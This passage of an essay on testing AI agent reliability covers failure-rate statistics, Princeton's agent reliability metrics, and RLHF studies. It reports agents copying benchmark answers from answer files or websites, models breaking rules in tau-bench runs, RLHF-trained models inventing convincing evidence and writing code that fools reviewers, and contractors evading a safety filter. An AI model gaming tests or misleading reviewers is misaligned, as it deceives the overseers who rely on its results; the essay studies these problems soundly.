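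The same pattern makes trial runs informative. If GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, its chance of success on an unknown task is 50% before any trial. That chance rises to 83% after one success and 94% after three straight successes, but falls to 17% if the first attempt fails. A company with a recurring task can therefore learn more from a few attempts at it than from the published time horizon, provided that later cases are the same task and not just tasks of similar length.

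A few attempts can't establish high reliability, however. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task still has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row (0.9⁶). GPT-5 may fail once in ten or twenty attempts at some of the tasks on which it "always" succeeded.

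## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A company that can tolerate only one failure in 5,000 refunds learns little from six correct ones in a row. The number of trials it needs is easy to calculate, but the failure rates that aviation requires would take too many trials for anyone to complete.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

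(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This means a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a stroke, the risk of a stroke could still be as high as one in 1,000.

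| Reliability | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 20,000 refunds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (two nines) | 300 | 11 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4.5 days |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 6 weeks |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 15 months |
| 99.9999% | 3 million | 12.5 years |
| 99.99999% | 30 million | 125 years |
| 99.999999% | 300 million | 1,250 years |
| 99.9999999% (nine nines) | 3 billion | 12,500 years |

The retailer with the refund agent can tolerate one wrong refund in 5,000, so it needs 15,000 refunds without a mistake to show that the agent is reliable enough. Someone has to check every refund, which costs $15,000 at the clerk's rate of $1 each.

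A system that only just meets the limit will fail this test 95% of the time. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing, and at a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%. The retailer therefore needs either an agent much better than its target or a longer test that allows some failures. If the test allows one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the test needs roughly 24,000 refunds. If it allows two, the bound is 6.3/n and the test needs 31,500. The retailer should choose the length in advance, because extending a failed test until the agent passes will raise the chance of passing a bad system above 5%.

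The trials also have to be independent. An agent often gets the same result each time it attempts a given task, so 30 runs of each of ten tasks are closer to ten trials than to 300. Repeated runs help measure consistency, but they don't replace testing on a wide range of tasks.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

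That is the best case, in which no one dies during the test. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 580 million. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. If they were 20% safer, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing it, and an 80% chance would take 11 billion.

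| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than people's, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than people's (80% chance of proving it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test mileage required grows roughly with the inverse square of the cars' safety advantage over human drivers, so halving that advantage about quadruples the miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 5% advantage would take 215 billion miles.

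A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) asked why anyone would test with only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. The objection is fair, but with a fleet that large, members of the public would be riding in the cars or walking in front of them before anyone had shown that the cars were safe. Robotaxi companies have built up much of their mileage this way.

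### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing that a condition meets this limit would take 3 billion failure-free hours. The example fleet of 1,000 airliners would log only 75 million hours in its 25-year life. Even if the condition never occurred in that time, the record would show only that its rate was below 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is forty times the limit.

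In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the target failure rate faster. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and those that remain hardly ever appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in a military-style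 command and control system, where total testing time rose from 22 times the system's average time between failures early on to 70 times later.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can test for independence in very reliable software either. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one, although the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than if the versions failed independently.

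Littlewood and Strigini looked at how far into the future a clean record reaches. In a simple version of their formula,

chance of no failure in the next t hours = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours in the test and b is the number of such hours that any earlier evidence is worth. With no earlier evidence, b is zero, so a billion clean hours give only even odds of another billion. If a company tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more, b has to be 999,000. In other words, nearly all of its confidence must come from something other than the test.

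### What can replace some of the testing

A developer's record of ten successes in a row is not enough to provide such confidence when a failure would be catastrophic. If its last ten systems all met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. This estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. Nobody has a good way to measure how similar two programs are, and I don't know of one for language models either.

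Proof can cover parts of a system. A programmer might prove that the payment code never refunds more than the customer paid, whatever the agent requests, and testing would then only have to check for smaller mistakes. However, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If the description leaves out a second way to send money, the proof does not rule out overpayments made that way.

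Simulation looks more promising for AI agents than it did for flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system gets one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to even their extreme target takes only 16 days. Flight controls get ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed saves no time. A refund agent gets inputs less often, and the retailer can run thousands of copies of it on old complaints. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computers had made much longer tests possible, but warned that confidence then depends on whether the test software and its answer key are trustworthy.

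Testers can also use the rate of less severe failures to estimate the rate of the worst ones. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, which is why the first row of the mileage table falls from 275 million miles for deaths to 3.9 million for injuries. This works only if the ratio stays the same. A driverless car might avoid most minor collisions but occasionally fail to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed, and its injury rate would then make it look safer than it is.

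Researchers have also tried to learn more from each trial by estimating how likely a query is to produce a bad output, instead of only recording whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used the pattern among the riskiest queries to forecast the risk in sets up to 1,000 times as large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar result, in which 30% of its 7,725 queries were enough to predict the risk from the worst of the rest. In both papers, however, the queries whose risk was forecast came from the same source as the test queries.

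Finally, a company can accept some uncertainty and limit how much it could lose. If the agent has issued n refunds without a mistake, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the next n refunds should contain fewer than three mistakes on average, but the next 100n could contain 300. Increasing the volume gradually therefore keeps the possible loss in proportion to the evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as results come in, and Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly setting looser targets early in a system's life.

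Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can still measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini say they never meant to set a universal limit on the reliability a developer can show, which depends on the system and the budget. Under early 1990s guidelines, designers in Britain's nuclear industry could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that failure rate takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible.

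### How a test can give the wrong rate

The calculations so far assume that testers grade every refund correctly. Errors in the answer key limit how low a failure rate the test can measure, just as broken tasks would in METR's tests. If the key marks one correct refund in 1,000 as a mistake, those false alarms alone would put the measured failure rate at five times the retailer's limit. Having a second person review every apparent failure removes most of these false alarms, and it takes little work because there are few to review.

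Failures that testers miss are more dangerous because they make a system look more reliable than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked before trusting a report of no side effects. If testers see no failures in n trials but would notice only a share d of them, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(n × d). For example, if a clerk checking an AI agent's refunds catches nine in ten wrong ones, 15,000 apparently clean refunds provide only as much evidence as 13,500 checked perfectly. If another AI model does the grading and shares the agent's misunderstanding of the returns policy, d could be close to zero for those mistakes, and a longer test wouldn't help.

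The test cases must also resemble the real work. Suppose 1% of complaints involve foreign currency and the agent gets a fifth of those wrong. Its failure rate is at least 0.2%, ten times the limit, but a test with only domestic orders would not show this. The retailer can fix that by drawing test cases at random from recent complaints, at least until its customers change, but the sample won't include situations that have never come up. Anthropic said in 2026 that its pre-release audits had given no warning of four serious incidents it later found in its records. Its tests had not covered the circumstances in which the incidents occurred, and it described building tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

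A record without failures also applies only to the version of the system that was tested, so a company has to retest whatever a new prompt, model, tool or workflow affects, as Pan and colleagues advise. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse without limit, and that the only way to be sure about a fix seems to be another long run without failures. At 20,000 refunds a month, the retailer needs about 23 days to process 15,000 refunds. If its supplier updates the model every two weeks, each version will be replaced before live use can provide enough evidence about it.

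Rerunning saved cases is much faster, but it is a fair test only if nobody has used those cases to improve the agent. If developers have adjusted the prompt until the agent passes all 15,000, a perfect score is little evidence that it will rarely fail on other cases, so the retailer needs new ones.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random testing is slow to find rare failures. Testers can instead search for inputs that make the system fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They had a language model continue short stories, and trained a second model as a filter to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. They counted a failure whenever the filter let such a continuation through.

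Contractors rewrote passages so that the filter would miss descriptions of injuries. A tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's output and suggested replacements. The researchers then trained the filter on the successful attacks. After this training, contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13.

The training made no measurable difference on random passages. The researchers collected 100,033 of them and had two people label each one, with a third settling any disagreement. Of the 2,447 passages that contained injuries, the original filter and the fully trained filter each missed two, and an intermediate version missed three. These counts are too small to estimate the miss rates precisely, since two misses are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.26% and three with a rate of up to 0.32%. All the versions also blocked about a quarter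 of harmless passages.

A few months later, Redwood Research said in a retrospective that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher had got past the filter in only about 40 minutes, with a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the filter learning to recognise the contractors' style. Attacks had become harder to find partly because the contractors kept using tricks the filter had already seen.

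A search like this can't give a failure rate, because the rate depends on how often each bad input turns up in real use. Testers might find 1,000 strange sentences that make the refund agent fail but no customer will ever write. Or they might find only one failure, on a phrase that appears in a tenth of complaints. Knowing that it took 26 minutes to find a failure doesn't tell them which case they are in. Finding nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the rate either, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

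Searching for failures is still worthwhile because it can reveal how bad a failure might be and what causes it. Searching is also closer to real use when someone wants the system to fail. A fraudster who discovers a sentence that triggers an undeserved refund will send it repeatedly, so an input that was one in a million during testing can become common within a day.

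## Measuring whether an agent fails consistently and predictably

A failure rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two refund agents are each right 90% of the time. One always fails on foreign-currency orders, which are a tenth of the total, and the other fails at random. If a clerk takes over the foreign-currency orders, the first agent can safely handle the rest alone, but the second would still get about a tenth of them wrong.

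### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running each task several times tells the two agents apart. Researchers report the results in two ways. pass@k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

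With eight tries, the two agents get very different scores:

| Agent (90% accurate) | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at random | 99.999999% | 43% |
| Always fails on the same tenth | 90% | 90% |

pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the successful try. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent attempt a bug fix eight times and keep the version that passes. A refund agent gets no such second chance, because the customer receives whatever it decides the first time. For work like that, pass^k is more informative, since it shows on how many kinds of complaint the retailer can expect the right answer every time.

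### The Princeton study

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and car safety. They measured these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
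| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the time and money spent vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when someone rewords the request, relative to normal |
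| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total, so a retailer that cares about correct refunds but not the order in which the agent looks things up shouldn't choose an agent by its overall score.

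The score isn't a probability either. An agent that scores 0.89 doesn't necessarily work 89% of the time, so the score can't be used in the formula for expected harm. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't measure reliability as engineers define it, over a stated period and under stated conditions, because nobody can yet specify the range of tasks and conditions an agent will meet.

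The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The paper describes five runs of each task. When a model had a setting to switch off random word choice, they used it, but results still varied, partly because servers handle requests in different batches and round calculations differently.

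The robustness tests used five GPT-4o rewrites of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. The tests also renamed data fields, changed date and time formats, and simulated faults such as timeouts in 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

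### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that, for each of the three companies, accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases while reliability improved only a little. They publish the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% for the worst model to 80% for the best, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

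The following scores come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | – | – | 60.3% | 0.81 |
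| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

A model that is right 17% of the time still scores 0.69 for reliability, so reliability has much less room to rise than accuracy. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall in each measure a new model removed. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the error rate on τ-bench fell by 48% and the gap between the reliability score and 1 fell by 42%, so reliability nearly kept pace with accuracy. Reliability did lag on GAIA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro but closed only about a fifth of the reliability gap.

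Princeton also reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. On its *Benchmark* page, Opus 4.7 appears to have scored 73% for accuracy and 0.84 for reliability, compared with 69% and 0.85 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7's reliability didn't improve because it was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA, and the Brier score penalises underconfidence as heavily as overconfidence. A retailer would lose money if an agent were overconfident about wrong refunds, but would lose only some of a clerk's time if it were underconfident about correct ones.

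Calibration has improved in most recent models, but discrimination hasn't improved everywhere. An agent that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk decide which refunds to check. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 gave a success higher confidence than a failure 72% of the time, up from 57% for GPT-5.2 (guessing would give 50%). On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash made far fewer mistakes than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence was less useful for finding them, because the same measure fell from 77% to 57%.

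Nearly all the models coped well with tool faults and changed formats. Rewording the request did more harm, especially on GAIA, where one model lost about a third of its accuracy. The fault test was mild, which may explain why agents tolerated broken tools better than typos. In the published code outline, 20% of calls fail at first, and the test program retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in an error that reaches the agent. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with an unreliable payment system.

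Recent models also broke fewer rules than 2024 models, though GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in 6% of its τ-bench runs. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, its harm score was 0.40, which means its violations had an average severity of 0.6. A medium violation counts as 0.5 and only a high one counts as more, so at least one violation must have been high.

### What consistency means task by task

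The τ-bench scores make it possible to work out roughly what happened on individual tasks. Researchers used 26 tasks, and the published accuracies for these models are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs per task better than the five in the paper. With three runs, the accuracy and outcome consistency of the two OpenAI models leave only a few possibilities:

| Tasks out of 26 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
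|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Failed every time | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.5 completed about 50% more tasks on every attempt than GPT-5.2, which raised pass^3 from 50% or slightly less to about 70%. Outcome consistency hardly changed, because that metric gives as much credit for always failing as for always succeeding. The least accurate model on GAIA, which was right 13% of the time, scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as models that were right about 70% of the time. When a model that used to fail a task every time starts to succeed sometimes, its consistency falls. Reliability therefore lags behind accuracy partly because of how Princeton measures consistency. Pass^k is a better measure of how much work someone can hand over to an agent.

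GPT-5.5 got the same result in every run on 21 of the 26 tasks, or 81%. This is close to the 83% in Nguyen and Fithian's data on repeated runs of METR's tasks, which covered different models and different work. In both cases, agents either succeeded every time or failed every time on most tasks.

When an agent fails the same task every time, people can easily predict the failure, but automated checks have trouble catching it. A company might run an agent twice on each complaint and send the complaint to a clerk if the answers differ. This would catch many errors on tasks that the agent only sometimes fails. But between six and nine of GPT-5.5's 16 failed runs were on tasks that it failed every time, and unless it failed in a different way each time, a second run would have given the same wrong answer. Voting across several runs has the same weakness. It made it possible to solve a million-step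 puzzle reliably, but it lowered accuracy on moves that a model usually got wrong.

### How the study's own measurements went wrong

Rabanser and colleagues had to correct their consistency metric after four readers independently spotted a mistake in the preprint. The original formula compared the variation between runs with the most that was possible at the agent's success rate. But it used a version of the variance designed for estimating a larger population from a sample, which was too big by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. Any task with mixed results therefore got a score below zero, which the program rounded up to zero. An agent that was right four times in five got the same score as one that was right twice. The corrected formula for each task is

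consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Four successes in five now give 0.36, two in five give 0.04, and five or none give 1.

The old average was the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. In their essay about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, whereas the final scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Much of the difference comes from the change in formula, so the higher scores don't show that agents became much more consistent.

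Even the corrected metric overstates the consistency of an agent tested only a few times. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of zero, but some of its runs will agree by luck, so it would score 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

The researchers also found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. Each question's folder included a file with the correct answer, which the agent could open. File paths contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could identify the test it was taking. And because many questions require web browsing, agents could visit websites that host copies of GAIA, and many looked up the answers there. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which introduced the testing software that Princeton used, had already described agents searching for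 the benchmark on HuggingFace, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Copying raises accuracy, and it probably raises consistency too, since the copied answer is the same every time.

Faults in the test can also make an agent look worse than it is. A missing software component made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file. On τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answers in the key, and the researchers eventually dropped all 24. Princeton lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53% accuracy on the original set and 72% on the 26 verified tasks. Its predictability score also rose, from 0.56 to 0.78, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

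### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately built their metrics so that gains in accuracy wouldn't automatically count as gains in reliability, which makes it easier to find a gap between the two. Readers might suspect that they picked metrics to fit their conclusion. They reply that they took the four dimensions from established engineering fields and chose the metrics before running any experiments. This is a good answer to that suspicion, but it doesn't address the problem that outcome consistency rewards repeated failure.

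They concede that they used only two benchmarks and ran each with only one set of agent software. They plan to test widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. τ-bench is also small, with only 26 tasks, so a single task moves accuracy by almost four percentage points. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the scores are a better guide to which qualities tend to lag than to how reliable today's agents are.

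Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency and calibration matter until agents are accurate enough, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work, and say current agents are far from it. They accept that consistency and calibration will stop mattering after that, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. At 99% accuracy, however, the refund agent still issues 200 wrong refunds a month, and the retailer can prevent them cheaply only if they have something in common or the agent marks them as doubtful.

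Finally, reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. The researchers note that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect that trend to hold, because they think each further nine will take as much work as the one before. They can't test this with their data, since none of their models had reached even one nine of accuracy (90%) on either benchmark.

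### A minimal test before deployment

A company can find out most of what it needs about its own agent without twelve metrics. For the retailer, a test might look like this:

1. Draw 200 recent complaints at random and add a few of each rare but expensive kind. Have two people agree on the right refund for each one, and store the answers where the agent can't read them.
2. Run every complaint five times with the model, instructions and tools that customers will get, restoring the order database after each run. Ask the agent for its confidence each time.
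3. Sort the complaints into those it always got right, those it always got wrong and those with mixed results. Look for what the failures have in common.
4. Repeat the test with the requests reworded the way customers write, and again with tool errors that actually reach the agent.
5. Work out what share of the wrong refunds the clerk would catch by checking only the tenth with the lowest confidence. If it is about 10%, the agent's confidence is useless for this purpose.
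6. Add up what the errors would have cost. Read the full record of every failure and of some successes, in case the agent got the right answer by breaking a rule or finding the key.

The main test takes about 1,000 runs, which cost about $1,000 to check at the clerk's rate of $1 each. If the failures are mostly of one kind, the retailer can keep that kind of case away from the agent. If they are scattered but the agent's confidence is low when it is wrong, the clerk can check the doubtful cases. If they are scattered and the agent is confident even when it is wrong, the retailer has no cheap way to find them, and the error rate has to come down before the agent can work alone.

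A test this small can't show that the agent meets the limit of one wrong refund in 5,000. Showing that still takes 15,000 refunds without a mistake. But the small test should come first, because an agent that fails it isn't worth testing on 15,000 refunds.

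## Whether errors get rarer and easier to notice as language models grow

A clerk who reviews the refund agent's work can prevent losses only from the mistakes the clerk notices. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot. Anyone who relies on human review therefore needs to know both how many errors the model makes and how many the reviewer misses.

### Wrong, unanswered and unnoticed

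A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer, for instance by saying that it doesn't know. A model that declines less often can therefore give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions in 100 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. If a new model gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines 5, it gives 20 more right answers but also 15 more wrong ones.

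The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a person notices before those answers do harm. The rate of uncaught errors is the error rate times the share of errors the person misses. For example, suppose a company replaces an assistant that gets 10% of its drafts wrong with one that gets 2% wrong. If the reviewer noticed 90% of the old assistant's errors but notices only 40% of the new one's, the share of drafts with uncaught errors rises from 1% to 1.2%.

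| Per 1,000 drafts | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 20 |
| Noticed | 90 | 8 |
| Uncaught | 10 (1%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The new assistant's error rate is a fifth of the old one's, but the share of errors that the reviewer misses has risen sixfold, so slightly more errors go uncaught. The reviewer would have to notice half of the new assistant's errors to keep the number of uncaught errors the same.

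A falling detection rate doesn't always mean that more errors get through, though. Suppose 90 of the old assistant's errors were obvious and 10 were subtle. If the new one avoids 80 of the obvious errors and makes no new ones, detection falls from 90% to 50%, but the same 10 subtle errors get through. For more errors to get through at the same volume, something else would have to change, such as the model giving wrong answers where it used to decline, its mistakes becoming more convincing, or the reviewer checking less carefully. Lijo's experiment and the studies that Naito cites suggest that reviewers check less when they expect few errors. Other researchers have looked at changes in the models' answers.

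### From refusals to wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were OpenAI's GPT models, from a small version of GPT-3 up to GPT-4. Ten were from Meta's LLaMA series, and twelve were from BLOOM, built by an open scientific collaboration. Some of the models had only been trained to continue text. Others had also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often with human feedback. Nine of the tuned models had an untuned counterpart of the same size, which helped separate the effects of tuning and size.

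They gave the models five types of task:

| Task | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24,427 and 7,120 | More digits to carry |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | Less well-known cities |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Higher difficulty ratings from people |
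| Transforming information | List a patient's prescribed drugs alphabetically | Longer texts and bigger changes |

The researchers used volunteers' expectations to score every question from 0 to 100, an estimate of the percentage of people who would get it wrong. The addition in the table scored 35 and the anagram (of "quoting") scored 50. The researchers asked the models every question in 15 wordings, and a program sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, wrong and avoidant. In a separate experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were right.

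Larger and tuned models were right more often, and rewording a question changed their results less. But they also declined to answer far less often, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong, so the tuned models gave more wrong answers overall than the untuned ones.

All the models did better on questions that people find easier, but almost none were free of mistakes at any level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. GPT-4 was nearly perfect only on the easier science questions, and no LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level. People checking the answers often overlooked errors on hard questions. Even with the larger models, there was no range of easy questions where users were safe because either the model made no errors or people could spot them.

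### Where "less reliable" fits

Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern people can understand and work around. Early models failed at nearly all additions, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers but might still fail to add 3,913 and 92. Someone who has seen a model get a long sum right has good reason to trust it with a short one, and will be misled when it fails. The models did become less reliable in this sense, and also for any job in which a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

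The claim that larger models become less reliable misleads anyone who takes it to mean that they were less accurate. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, an outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, summarised the study as showing that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. The study found that their accuracy on those questions hardly improved. The title of AlphaGalileo's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, omits the qualification "from a human point of view", which Schellaert used in the text.

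The study also gives the older models too much credit for prudence. Its avoidant category includes replies that failed to address the question, so an untuned model got the same credit for going off topic as for saying it didn't know. Some of the avoidance that tuning removed was therefore incompetence rather than caution. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score for prudence but be useless.

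Whether fewer refusals are worth more errors depends on how much harm an error does. In the example with 100 questions, the new model gives 20 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 20/15, or 1.33, times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers may meet that condition when the model suggests birthday presents, but not when it answers questions about refunds.

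### Whether training on human approval makes errors more convincing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common form of instruction tuning. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a mistake, an answer that contains it can score as well as a correct one. Training might therefore produce wrong answers that look right.

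Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

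The researchers trained the first model in two ways, once with a reward based on judgments of the same kind of argument and once with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers. To imitate a hurried human reviewer, they rewarded the programming model for a program as long as it passed the two simplest tests.

| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
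|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about passages and 18 for programs, while accuracy barely improved. If a model's error rate stays the same, increases of this size mean that 50–60% more errors go unnoticed.

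The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test. On the passages, the trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

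These results need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The model that assigned the rewards never received the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

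Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for passages with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the cut passages.

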